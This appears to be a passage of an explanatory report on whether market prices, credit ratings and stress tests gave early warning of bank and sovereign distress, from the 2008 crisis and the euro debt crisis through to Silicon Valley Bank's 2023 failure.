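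*The Turner Review*, which the FSA published in March 2009, concluded that market prices could not be expected to do much to restrain banks' risk-taking, and that the main restraint had to come from regulation and supervision. That is hard to dispute for the years before 2007, though prices that fail to restrain a bank may still be useful to outside observers.

### When lenders expect a rescue

One common explanation for the low spreads is an implicit guarantee: lenders assumed that governments would not let large banks fail. Extending the earlier formula shows what such a belief does to a price:

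spread ≈ yearly default probability × (1 − recovery rate) × (1 − probability of rescue)

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance each year of being unable to pay its debts, and lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed. Without any hope of rescue, the spread is 120 basis points. If lenders see a 75% chance that the government would pay them in full, the spread is only 30 basis points. If the bank's chance of default then doubles, the spread rises by another 30 basis points, rather than the 120 it would rise without any hope of rescue, and an outsider could easily overlook the change.

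Rescues usually protect lenders rather than shareholders, so the prices of a bank's debt and shares can move in opposite directions. Bear Stearns's five-year CDS spread fell by more than 350 basis points over the weekend of its rescue, while its shares lost 90% of their value. Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, based a test on this difference, using data on 31 large American financial institutions from 2004 to 2010.

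When a healthy company loses value, shareholders bear nearly all of the loss. As the company gets closer to default, lenders bear more of it, so a given fall in the share price should go with a larger rise in the CDS spread. Hett and Schmidt therefore checked whether spreads responded more strongly to share prices at riskier banks. They measured risk in three ways: the size of future share price swings implied by option prices, the relative cost of insuring against a very large fall, and the bank's dependence on short-term borrowing. If lenders come to expect a rescue, a bank's riskiness should have less effect on how strongly its spread responds to its share price.

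Before the Bear Stearns rescue, all three measures mattered. Afterwards, the two option-based measures stopped mattering for investment banks, a statistically significant change. Large institutions as a group showed a similar but less certain pattern, and the full sample showed no significant change. The link broke down throughout the financial sector only after Lehman failed. It remained intact at non-financial companies, which makes it less likely that general market turmoil explains the result. The test can detect changes in lenders' expectations of a rescue, but not how strong those expectations were to begin with. Hett and Schmidt also had only five usable months of data between the Bear Stearns rescue and Lehman's failure.

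Lehman's own prices followed much the same pattern. Its credit spreads halved between March and June 2008, according to Macroresilience's *A Lesson From Lehman and Bear Stearns* (2013). In June its shares fell to a six-year low after it removed two top executives, yet investors bid up some of its bonds. GlobalCapital's *Credit Through the Looking-Glass* reported that when Lehman declared a $2.9 billion loss, its CDS spread was 220 basis points, 80 below the previous week's high.

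Lenders stayed fairly calm about Lehman until shortly before it failed. In September a hoped-for investment by the state-owned Korea Development Bank fell through, and Lehman's spread jumped by 125 basis points to between 420 and 450, according to GlobalCapital's *No relief for Lehman*. If lenders expected to recover 40%, that spread implied a default probability of only about 7% a year. Lehman went bankrupt within days. Anyone who had relied on its spread over the summer would have thought lenders trusted the firm, when they were counting on the government to support it.

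Min doubts that implicit guarantees can explain the calm before July 2007. A guarantee should dull lenders' reactions at all times, but lenders went from unconcerned to extremely sensitive within weeks. Share prices support this objection, because shareholders could not count on a rescue and were also untroubled in 2006. Min's preferred explanation is that much of banks' funding comes from people who treat it as a form of money. Someone who lends a bank cash overnight wants it back in the morning and has little reason to study the bank's mortgages. This makes sense for short-term lenders, but it explains less well why sellers of five-year CDS protection charged so little. The most likely explanation is that most investors misjudged mortgages before July 2007, and that expected rescues seriously distorted prices from March 2008.

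### How useful the lead was

Whether share prices gave early warning of this crisis depends on what they are compared with. They gave warning 17 months before Lehman failed, while the Tier 1 ratio gave almost none. But that warning came more than a year after the first public signs of a housing downturn, and even longer after the risky lending itself.

A signal that late could still have done some good. A regulator who took the falling share prices of spring 2007 seriously could have told banks to stop paying dividends and raise capital while investors were still willing to supply it, but by then the banks had made or bought the bad loans.

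## Mortgage securities and a mistake shared by buyers, raters and regulators

Much of the money banks lost in 2007–2009 had gone into securities made from mortgages. The safest-looking ones carried an AAA rating, the highest an agency can give, and investors bought them at prices that implied almost no risk. Rating agencies, investors and regulators all considered them safe, largely because they shared one belief about house prices.

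### How pooling made risky loans look safe

A bank can put thousands of mortgages into a pool and sell investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims come in slices called tranches. The bottom slice takes the first losses and earns a higher interest rate in return. The top slice loses nothing until losses have wiped out the slices below it.

An example pool holds 100 loans of $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The bottom slice absorbs the first $2 million of losses, and the top slice is the other $8 million. If a borrower defaults, the lender recovers half the loan, so each default costs $50,000 and the top slice is safe unless more than 40 borrowers default. Each borrower has a 6% chance of defaulting.

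If defaults are independent, because borrowers lose their jobs or fall ill at unrelated times, about six borrowers will default, and the chance that more than 40 will is less than one in a trillion.

Now suppose defaults have a common cause. There is a 95% chance that house prices rise, in which case four borrowers default, and a 5% chance that prices fall everywhere, in which case 44 do. Each borrower's chance of default is still 6%, but the top slice now has a 5% chance of losing money.

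| | Borrowers who default | Loss on bottom slice | Loss on top slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults (typical result) | 6 | 15% | none |
| Common cause, house prices rise (95% chance) | 4 | 10% | none |
| Common cause, house prices fall (5% chance) | 44 | 100% | 2.5% |

Past data would not reveal the danger if house prices had risen in every year on record. Loans whose defaults share a common cause would even look slightly safer than loans that default independently.

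Banks then repeated the process. They took lower slices, most of them rated BBB (near the bottom of investment grade), from 90 to 100 mortgage pools and combined them into a new security called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The CDO was also divided into slices, and agencies rated the top ones AAA.

Suppose a CDO consists of the bottom slices from 100 pools like the one above, and its own bottom slice absorbs the first 20% of losses. If house prices rise, the mortgage slices lose 10%, which the CDO's bottom slice absorbs, so its top slice is safe. If prices fall everywhere, all 100 mortgage slices become worthless together, and the CDO's top slice loses everything.

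Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) report in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that, among the securities banks created in 2006, investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage bonds but on about 90% of the AAA slices of CDOs made from subprime bonds.

The first figure probably makes the mortgage bonds look better than they were. *Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis* (Saleuddin and Jansson, 2021) explains that a top slice may not record a loss until it matures, up to 30 years later, even when the pool plainly cannot repay it. In a Morgan Stanley deal it describes, losses had wiped out every slice below AAA by February 2010. One of the six AAA slices repaid its investors in full, and the other five ended up rated just above default.

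### Correct losses, wrong probabilities

Banks' mortgage analysts understood what falling house prices would do. In August 2005 Lehman Brothers published estimates of the losses on a pool of new subprime loans, along with the probability of each scenario:

| House prices over the next few years | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rising by about 5% a year or more (three scenarios) | 80% | 1–6% |
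| Flat ("pessimistic") | 15% | 11.1% |
| Falling by 5% a year ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's loss estimates were good. House prices fell more than the "meltdown" scenario assumed, and by 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22% on loans from that period. The mistake was in the probabilities. A meltdown was given a 5% chance, which added less than one percentage point to the expected loss on the pool, while a 50% chance would have added more than eight.

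Lehman's optimism had little support in history. Foote and colleagues cite Robert Shiller's calculation that American house prices rose by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. But other banks were just as hopeful. JPMorgan's analysts were still forecasting a quick recovery well into 2007, after prices had begun to fall.

CDO analysts made a different mistake. Mortgage analysts modeled individual loans, so they could ask what would happen if every house lost 10% of its value. CDO analysts worked in separate teams and used past market data, including the price of insuring BBB slices against default, to estimate how often those slices would fail together. These prices had not moved together much, because the data covered no national fall in house prices. The analysts treated investors' calm as evidence that the slices were safe, and the resulting AAA ratings reassured investors.

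The two methods could lead to contradictory conclusions inside one bank. At the peak of the boom, mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB slices of subprime deals. Meanwhile, UBS was creating CDOs out of such slices and keeping many for itself.

### Did insiders know better?

If people in the business had privately expected a crash, they could have protected their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked whether they did. They picked 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, mostly from the guest list of the industry's main conference in January 2006, and used public records to trace every home the managers bought or sold from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who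 did not specialize in real estate.

If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, in 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with seven for the stock analysts and eight for the lawyers. They were also less likely than either group to sell a home that year without replacing it. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers at firms that bought the securities, the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers knew the securities were bad.

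The evidence has gaps. The difference from the stock analysts in 2005 was statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers was not. The managers' incomes had also risen faster during the boom. Property records cannot show whether someone was betting against housing in another way. Still, someone who expected a housing crash would be unlikely to buy a second house.

Companies' losses also suggest that insiders shared the mistake. According to Foote and colleagues, six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned businesses that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into the bank's two hedge funds that failed in 2007. The biggest winner, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, made $15 billion. He had not traded mortgages before, and he based his case against them mainly on a chart of past house prices.

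Many economists put more weight on incentives. Lenders who planned to sell their loans had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, and Cheng and colleagues accept that there is ample evidence of this. They also mention emails, revealed in later lawsuits, in which people who worked on CDOs called mortgage securities garbage.

Rating agencies had bad incentives too, since the banks that paid them could shop around for the most lenient agency. *The Financial Crisis and Credibility of Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2013) adds that agencies faced little competition over quality and that American courts had largely protected them from lawsuits over bad ratings. After July 2007, ordinary companies' CDS spreads responded less to changes in their ratings. Investors had evidently lost some trust in the agencies, but that doesn't show whether bias or honest error caused the failures.

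Foote and colleagues reply that banks paid for ratings on both mortgage bonds and CDOs, yet AAA ratings failed far more often on CDOs. This is a good objection to the idea that conflicts of interest explain everything. But a conflict of interest may do the most harm where a rating agency has the most room for judgment, and CDO ratings depended on a correlation that nobody could observe directly.

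Incentives probably explain much of the careless lending, but mistaken beliefs better explain why banks kept so many of the securities. The difference matters when trying to learn from market prices, because insiders who believe a security is safe have no hidden knowledge of its risk for the price to reveal.

### The ABX index, 2006–2008

The ABX, a family of indices that began trading on January 19, 2006, made it much easier to bet against subprime mortgages. Fender and Scheicher (2008), in *The ABX*, describe how it worked. Each series combined CDSs on 20 subprime deals from one half-year, with separate indices for slices rated AAA, AA, A, BBB and BBB−. Buyers of this protection paid a fixed yearly premium, and the index price moved as expectations changed:

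price = 100 + present value of the premiums − present value of expected losses

A price near 100 meant that investors still thought the original premium was about right. If they expected half of the slices to become worthless immediately, the price would be about 50.

The first series covered loans from the second half of 2005, which Lehman had analyzed five months before trading began. Anyone who took Lehman's loss estimates and thought a fall in house prices more likely than Lehman did could have seen the danger from the first day, but few traders did. The indices showed no sign of trouble during 2006, although house prices had begun to fall and, as Min notes, the share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments had doubled in a year.

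The first clear warning came in February 2007, when banks reported their first losses on subprime loans and some of the lower-rated indices fell below 75. The AAA indices stayed close to 100.

Officials were still reassuring. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. Shafer (2013), in *Five Years Later*, recalls that economists at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury expected only moderate fallout, as did those in the private sector. Shafer, a former Treasury official and bank executive, blames a complacency that markets and regulators shared. (The parent company of the rating agency Standard & Poor's published the paper, which may help explain why it treats the agencies rather gently.)

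In July 2007 the rating agencies began their mass downgrades. The AAA indices began to drop only that month. DeHaan reports that the agencies eventually cut $1.9 trillion of securities from AAA to junk, a fall that almost never happens to corporate bonds in a normal year. In August an executive at AIG, an insurer that had sold a great deal of protection on CDOs, told investors it was hard to imagine a realistic scenario in which the company would lose even a dollar on that protection.

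The lower-rated indices led the rating agencies by about five months, but the AAA indices gave almost no lead. That was a serious limitation, because AAA slices made up around 80% of the value of a typical subprime deal.

Investors could have learned more about CDOs from the lower-rated indices than they seem to have done. Slices from 20 separate deals had lost value together, as one would expect if their losses had a common cause. A CDO made entirely of slices priced at 75 would already have lost a quarter of its value, more than the 20% cushion in the earlier example. Part of that fall may have reflected nervousness rather than expected losses, but the fall was a good reason to re-examine the AAA ratings in February instead of July.

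### Prices after the crash

The ABX then fell sharply. The BBB index for loans from late 2005 dropped from about 94 in June 2007 to less than 10 in June 2008. The AAA index for deals from early 2006 fell from close to 100 in June 2007 to 87 by the end of that year and 69 by June 2008.

The BBB price was reasonable, since losses did wipe out many BBB slices. The AAA price is harder to justify. If the price of 69 was purely a forecast of losses, investors expected the AAA slices to lose 31% of their value. In the earlier example, the top slice would lose that much only if about 90 of the 100 borrowers defaulted. The real threshold would be lower, because the AAA slices in the index were not the safest in their deals and lenders might recover less than half of each loan. But Foote and colleagues report that even in very bad deals, only about 70% of the loans ended in foreclosure.

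Stanton and Wallace (2011) concluded in *The Bear's Lair* that AAA prices during the crisis did not fit any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults. They also found that changes in these prices were only weakly related to how the loans were performing.

Fender and Scheicher offer a partial explanation. They compared the ABX with measures of default risk, interest rates, ease of trading and investors' willingness to take risks. They attributed a sizable part of the fall after summer 2007 to investors' growing reluctance to bear risk and fear of being unable to resell. Heavy betting against mortgages had also made the indices harder to trade, so a buyer of protection might have to pay a high price to find a seller. Their measures of fear and illiquidity were indirect, and they urged caution in interpreting the results.

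Saleuddin and Jansson consider ABX prices a reasonable but imperfect guide to value. They found that the condition of the mortgage market explained a substantial part of the index's movements from 2007 to 2013, and that investors did not sell indiscriminately. They disagree with Stanton and Wallace about how closely prices followed the loans. Their findings are easier to reconcile with the claim that AAA prices were too low, because a price can rightly fall on bad news and still fall too far.

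The errors were costly because banks used the ABX to value their holdings. In December 2007 UBS consulted it when it cut the value of its subprime investments by $10 billion. Yet the deals behind each ABX series were worth about $31 billion on average, less than the value of new mortgage securities issued in a typical month before the crisis. CNNMoney's *Behind Wall Street's subprime fear index* warned in November 2007 that traders' bets could skew the index.

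The AAA index was too high in early 2007 because most traders shared the optimistic forecast for house prices. A year later, it was probably too low because few investors would sell protection without a large reward for the risk. Someone who converted its price into a probability of loss would have been badly wrong both times. The fall in the lower-rated indices in February 2007 was a more useful signal, though house prices had already been falling for months.

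## Government debt and bank stress tests in the euro area, 2009–2012

Governments borrowed heavily during the banking crisis to rescue banks and support their economies. In late 2009, lenders began to doubt that some of the countries that share the euro could repay. Greece defaulted in March 2012, the first member of the European Union to do so. Throughout these years, rating agencies graded the governments' debt, and European supervisors ran public stress tests on banks that held it.

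### Nearly equal borrowing costs before the crisis

In the calm years before 2008, it cost almost nothing to insure any euro-area government's debt. Aizenman, Binici and Hutchison (2013), in *Credit ratings and the pricing of sovereign debt during the euro crisis*, report monthly averages of five-year CDS spreads from January 2005 to August 2012, in basis points:

| Government | Lowest monthly average | Highest monthly average |
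|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.4 | 102 |
| Ireland | 1.9 | 986 |
| Spain | 2.4 | 583 |
| Portugal | 4.1 | 1,323 |
| Greece | 5.1 | 10,633 |
| Italy | 5.8 | 536 |

At its cheapest, protection against default on $10 million of Greek debt cost about $5,000 a year, compared with $1,400 for German debt, even though the two governments' finances were very different. De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, compared countries' debts with their bond spreads over Germany. Before 2008, a government's debt had no detectable effect on its spread. From 2008 to 2011, extra debt worth 10% of a country's yearly output went with a spread about 1.2 percentage points higher.

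Credit ratings had distinguished between governments a little better than CDS prices had. In 2004 both Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated Greece A+, four notches below Germany's AAA. A+ was still a comforting grade, but it ranked Greece as clearly riskier than Germany, while CDS traders charged only a few basis points more to insure Greek debt.

The calm ended after a new Greek government admitted in October 2009 that the country's deficit was far larger than reported. Greek, Irish and Portuguese spreads climbed steeply from 2010. By autumn 2011 Italy and Spain were paying around 7% on two-year bonds, according to *ECB policies involving government bond purchases*. Irish and Portuguese two-year yields peaked at around 20%, and Greek yields exceeded 200%.

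### Spreads and credit ratings

European officials complained that rating agencies were making the crisis worse, because each downgrade raised the cost of borrowing. To measure the link, Aizenman and colleagues converted the ratings of 26 EU countries into numbers, one point per notch, and fitted an equation of this form to monthly data:

change in spread = a + b × (last month's change in spread) + c × (change in rating) + effects of share prices, commodity prices and market volatility + error

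On average, a one-notch upgrade went with a fall of about 45 basis points in the CDS spread, and a downgrade with a similar rise. A one-notch change went with a move of less than 2 basis points from 2005 to 2007, but 42 during the crisis, from 2008 to 2012. In the five hardest-hit countries, the move during the crisis was 55 basis points, compared with 11 in EU countries outside the euro.

Monthly data cannot show whether the rating or the spread moved first. *Market price effects of agency sovereign debt announcements* (Binici, Hutchison and Miao, 2020) uses daily data from 55 countries, many of them outside Europe. It is an event study, which tests whether prices moved abnormally around the date of some news. The test adjusts for movements in the average spread of all 55 countries.

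Over the day of a downgrade and the day after, the abnormal rise in spreads averaged 3.2% of the spread itself. That is about 10 basis points for a country with a spread of 310, the average for the five hardest-hit countries from 2005 to 2012. The samples differ, but the gap between 10 and 55 basis points suggests that much of the monthly movement came from other bad news around the time of the downgrade.

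Binici and colleagues also found that the average response to a downgrade shrank from 6.8% before the financial crisis to 2.2% after it, and they suggest that investors had come to discount the agencies' opinions. This seems to contradict the earlier result that ratings mattered more during the crisis. The percentage response probably shrank because spreads had been tiny before the crisis, when even a small rise was a large percentage increase. In basis points, the median rise after a downgrade grew from 1.4 to 4.7.

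The study found that market prices gave only modestly earlier warning than rating agencies did. Spreads did not rise abnormally in the eight weeks before a downgrade. But agencies often put a country on "negative watch" first, and 62% of those notices were followed by a downgrade within about three months. Spreads did rise abnormally between eight and three weeks before the notices, though they then fell back relative to other countries' spreads. The method may also miss some warnings because it treats a country's trend over the previous six months as normal, so a long, steady rise in spreads would not count as abnormal.

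### Two Irish banks that passed in July 2010

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published the results of a stress test of 91 banks on July 23, 2010, and seven of them failed. CEBS (2010) said the test would assess whether banks could absorb shocks that included losses on government debt.

Ireland's two largest banks passed the 2010 EU-wide stress test, which required a Tier 1 capital ratio of at least 6% after hypothetical losses. Bank of Ireland scored 7.1% and Allied Irish Banks 6.5%, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. The test assumed that banks would write off 12.8% of the value of Irish government debt, but not that Ireland would default outright. RTÉ noted that Allied Irish's result also depended on the bank raising €7.4 billion by the end of the year, with the government likely to cover any shortfall. Mail & Guardian's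 *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported that by late November both banks were waiting for bailout money from the EU and the International Monetary Fund.

Shareholders did not recognize that the result was misleading. When trading resumed, Allied Irish's shares rose 3.7% to 93 cents and Bank of Ireland's rose 3.6% to just under 77 cents, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*.

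### Dexia in 2011

The committee's successor, the European Banking Authority, tested 90 banks the following year. The pass mark was now 5%, under a stricter definition of capital. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that had specialized in lending to local authorities, passed easily. Its capital ratio fell only from 12.1% to 10.4% in the worst case, and FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* counted just eight banks with a better result.

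Less than three months after the results came out, Dexia needed a rescue. Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg offered guarantees of up to €90 billion. The Belgian and French governments put in another €5.5 billion in November 2012.

Market data had pointed the other way before the test results appeared. Acharya, Engle and Pierret, in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared the test with a measure called SRISK, which estimates how much capital a bank would lack if world share prices fell by 40% in six months:

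capital shortfall = k × debt − (1 − k) × (1 − expected fall in the bank's shares) × market value of its shares

Here k is the share of its assets that a bank should fund with capital, set at 5.5% for European banks. For example, a bank might have €100 billion of debt and shares worth €5 billion. If the way its shares usually fall in bad markets suggests they would lose 60% in this scenario, €2 billion would remain, and the bank would be about €3.6 billion short of capital.

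Acharya and colleagues used the same market data to calculate how risky each bank's assets were. By their measure, Dexia was among the riskiest quarter of banks, but by the official risk weights it was among the safest quarter. Across all the banks, the market measure helped predict which banks' shares would swing most over the next six months, and the official risk weights did not.

SRISK was far from perfect. It placed Crédit Agricole alongside Dexia, but Crédit Agricole did not need a state rescue, although it lost €6.5 billion in 2012. SRISK also put the total shortfall at €886 billion, against €1.2 billion in the official test of the same banks. This gap is weak evidence about the accuracy of either estimate, because SRISK assumed a much harsher shock and required more capital.

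Dexia's weakness could also be detected without share prices. Acharya and colleagues kept the official test's loss estimates but measured capital against total assets instead of risk-weighted assets, and found Dexia €9.5 billion short of capital. Much of the problem was the risk weights, as it had been for the banks that failed in 2008.

The European Commission defended the test by pointing out that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). But a stress test is supposed to cover that kind of deterioration.

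Acharya and colleagues argue that supervisors could not run a severe test without a plan to supply capital to the banks that failed it. When the United States tested its largest banks in 2009, it announced beforehand that government capital would be available, then told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* acknowledged that the European test was also meant to restore confidence, but that test came with no comparable commitment of capital.

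### Panic or public finances?

High spreads on government debt could mean that a country's finances were bad or that lenders were panicking. De Grauwe and Ji argue that panic is a particular danger in the euro area. Unlike a government that borrows in its own currency, a euro-area government cannot always get cash from its central bank, so it can run out of money if lenders refuse to renew its loans, much like a bank facing a run.

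Suppose a government must refinance €1,000 billion of debt and would rather default than pay more than €60 billion a year in interest. If lenders expect it to pay, they charge 4%, interest comes to €40 billion, and it pays. If they expect it to default, they charge 8%, interest comes to €80 billion, and it defaults. Lenders are right either way. A government willing to pay up to €90 billion would pay in both cases, and one willing to pay only €30 billion would default in both.

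To test the theory, De Grauwe and Ji estimated how much of the rise in spreads between early 2008 and autumn 2011 came from changes in debt, growth, competitiveness and foreign borrowing. When spreads surged at particular times and these factors could not explain it, they attributed the surge to market sentiment. By their estimate, public finances and the economy explained about 60% of the rise in Greece and about half in Ireland and Portugal, while sentiment explained most of the rise in Spain. They also examined 14 countries with their own currencies, including Britain, Japan and the United States. Some had debts just as large, but their spreads did not surge similarly.

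This method's weakness is that it counts anything missing from the chosen economic data as sentiment. Aizenman and colleagues point out that investors may have been expecting public finances to get worse. They also cite Beirne and Fratzscher, who attributed the rise mainly to worsening economic conditions and to investors paying more attention to them. Ireland's recorded government debt, for example, did not include the cost of bank rescues still to come, and in mid-2010 a lender had good reason to worry about Allied Irish Banks regardless of the stress test result.

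Greece's finances were clearly bad, and panic probably added a good deal to Spain's spread. But nobody at the time could have separated the effects of bad finances from those of panic with much confidence, and the estimates are still rough.

### The European Central Bank's promise

By July 2012 Spain and Italy were under "frenzied pressure" in financial markets, according to Reuters' *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act* (2012). On July 26 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told investors in London that the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro." He also said that spreads increasingly reflected "convertibility" risk, the risk that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency (*Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, 2012). He argued that the ECB could act against the part of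 a spread that did not come from the borrower's own condition.

The ECB followed up with a program for buying the bonds of governments that accepted certain conditions. Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, studied how markets reacted. They estimated that the announcements lowered two-year Italian and Spanish yields by about two percentage points, according to Central Banking's *ECB paper quantifies OMT benefits*, although the ECB had not yet bought a single bond under the program. (Two of the three researchers worked at the ECB.)

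A central bank's promise to buy a government's bonds, backed by unlimited money, can remove the risk of default. In the example above, the government defaults only because lenders charge 8%. If they believe the central bank will buy its bonds, they charge 4% and the government can pay. An implicit guarantee lowers a bank's spread without making its loans safer, but here the lower interest rate itself makes the borrower safer. The 2010 stress test could not do this for the Irish banks, because judging their capital adequate did not increase it.

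Similarly, a credible guarantee could save a data-center builder whose main problem is that nervous lenders won't refinance its debt, but it would not make an AI model less dangerous, because the model's behavior does not depend on what lenders believe.

This makes it hard to score the earlier warnings. Spain never defaulted, but it might well have without the ECB's promise, which the ECB made partly because Spain's spreads were so high. A simple count would still record those spreads as a false alarm. Examiners' grades are hard to score for the same reason when a bank recovers because its supervisor stepped in.

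Yields could have fallen even if the danger was real and not purely a matter of panic, because lenders would accept a lower yield from a government in poor shape if they expected the ECB to share the risk. *ECB policies involving government bond purchases* attributes 37% of the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields caused by this program and an earlier one to lower default risk, and 13% to less fear of a break-up of the euro. The other half came from easing a split in the market that had left too few investors willing to hold the bonds. On those figures, about half of the yield that the ECB removed had been a warning about default or break-up.

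## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023, the day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. Its failure was then the second-largest of any bank in American history. SVB owned bonds that were almost certain to pay in full, but their market value had fallen, and the bank's published accounts showed by how much. Investors could see the danger without an examiner's access, so SVB is a good test of whether they use public information.

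### How safe bonds sank a bank

Start-ups raised a great deal of money in 2021 and deposited much of it at SVB. The bank's deposits grew that year from $102 billion to $189 billion (Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer, 2023, *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run*). It took in far more than it lent and built up about $120 billion of highly rated bonds, mostly long-dated, fixed-rate mortgage bonds.

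Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and new bonds start to pay 4%, the old bond's price has to fall by about 20% before anyone will buy it. A bank that keeps the bond for ten years still gets every promised payment, but it earns only 1.5% a year while its depositors start to expect more.

Accounting rules hid much of this loss. A bank that declares it will hold a bond to maturity can record it at roughly the purchase price. It must use the market price for bonds it might sell. At the end of 2022, SVB had $91.3 billion of "held-to-maturity" bonds and $26.1 billion of "available-for-sale" ones. The held-to-maturity bonds had lost more than $15 billion in value. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) explains that this loss appeared only in a footnote and did not reduce the bank's reported capital. But if SVB sold any of these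 bonds early, it would have to record all the rest at market price.

The deposits made a sale more likely. The American government insures deposits up to $250,000, and about 94% of the money at SVB was uninsured. Unlike insured depositors, uninsured ones who doubt their bank have good reason to withdraw their money before everyone else does.

Suppose a bank's accounts show $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of capital, but its bonds are worth $9 billion less than the accounts show. The bank may well survive if depositors stay, because it can wait for the bonds to mature. If they leave, it has to sell the bonds, the loss exceeds its capital, and the last depositors to withdraw lose money. Fear that a bank will fail can therefore cause it to fail. De Grauwe and Ji made a similar argument about government debt in the euro area.

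### What the public could see

Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and colleagues (2024) give the dates of the public filings in *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run*. Combined with the other two accounts, they show who could have known what:

| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | SVB's share price peaks | Yes |
| March 17, 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates | Yes |
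| April 30, 2022 | Deadline for banks' first-quarter reports, which include losses on bonds | Yes |
| June 2022 | Rating agencies begin to warn of "emerging risks" at regional banks | Yes |
| August 2022 | Supervisors lower SVB's overall grade from 2 to 3 | No |
| December 2022 | An internal memo warns of trouble if SVB has to sell bonds to repay depositors | No |
| January 30, 2023 | Deadline for fourth-quarter reports | Yes |
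| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise $2.25 billion; Moody's downgrades it | Yes |
| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdraw $42 billion; the shares lose more than half their value | Yes |
| March 10, 2023 | Regulators close the bank | Yes |
| March 12, 2023 | The government guarantees all SVB deposits; the Federal Reserve offers banks loans against bonds at face value | Yes |
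| March 13, 2023 | Moody's warns that it may downgrade six other banks | Yes |

Rosengren and Comati found that SVB's credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's had barely changed before March 2023 and were still investment grade. They also tried a standard model that estimates the chance of default from share prices and accounting data, similar to the one that Gunther and colleagues had found mildly useful for the 1990s. The model also gave little warning, because it relied on accounts that left out the losses.

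The share price is harder to interpret. It fell a long way after November 2021, and Rosengren and Comati argue that supervisors should have asked why. That is reasonable, but the fall may have had nothing to do with SVB's bonds. The whole stock market fell in 2022, and from 2010 to mid-2020 only one of 119 banks had a share price that tracked technology shares more closely than SVB's did. Then, shortly before the bank failed, its shares did better than expected, the opposite of a warning. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues calculate that in January and February 2023 they returned an average of 0.43% a day more than the wider market could explain, or about 17% in all.

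### Testing whether investors were paying attention

One bank's share price moves for many reasons, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for a pattern across 71 other banks. They ranked banks by their unrealized losses on bonds, as a share of assets, and divided them into thirds. Each day they took the average return on the shares of the high-loss third and subtracted that of the low-loss third. Then they measured how closely bank shares in general followed this difference:

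bank's return above the safe interest rate = a + β × (return of high-loss banks − return of low-loss banks) + effects of the wider market and the bank's size + error

If shares in high-loss banks fall 3% in a day and those in low-loss banks fall 1%, the difference is −2%. With a β of 0.5, a typical bank's shares would fall an extra 1%. A β reliably above zero suggests that investors saw the losses as a danger to banks in general. The researchers calculated the same measure for uninsured deposits, low cash and low capital.

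The β for losses was indistinguishable from zero when interest rates first rose. It became significant in the 39 trading days that ended on August 19, 2022, and stayed significant until December 14. It then disappeared until the end of February 2023, although regional banks' losses were still high. Sensitivity to uninsured deposits was also intermittent, and disappeared after February 3. Over the full two months before the run, investors reacted to low cash and low capital, the traditional signs of a weak bank, but not to losses or uninsured deposits, which were about to matter most. Investors became sensitive to both again only with the run.

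Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues attribute this to limited attention, because investors cannot follow every risk at every bank and so react to whatever is in the news, then move on. Rating announcements provide some evidence. On March 13, shares in the five listed banks that Moody's had put on watch fell about 32% more than would be expected from the wider market's movement (23% without First Republic, which failed on May 1). Other regional banks fell about 2%. For the next month, the βs for losses and deposits were clearly above zero only at the banks on watch. The researchers conclude that investors learned something new from the notice.

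In April the agencies downgraded seven more banks. Their shares did not fall abnormally that day, so the downgrades probably contained no new information, but afterwards the shares became sensitive to losses and deposits. The agencies seem to have drawn investors' attention to these figures, which disclosure alone had not done. Investors may likewise overlook information that AI developers publish about their models.

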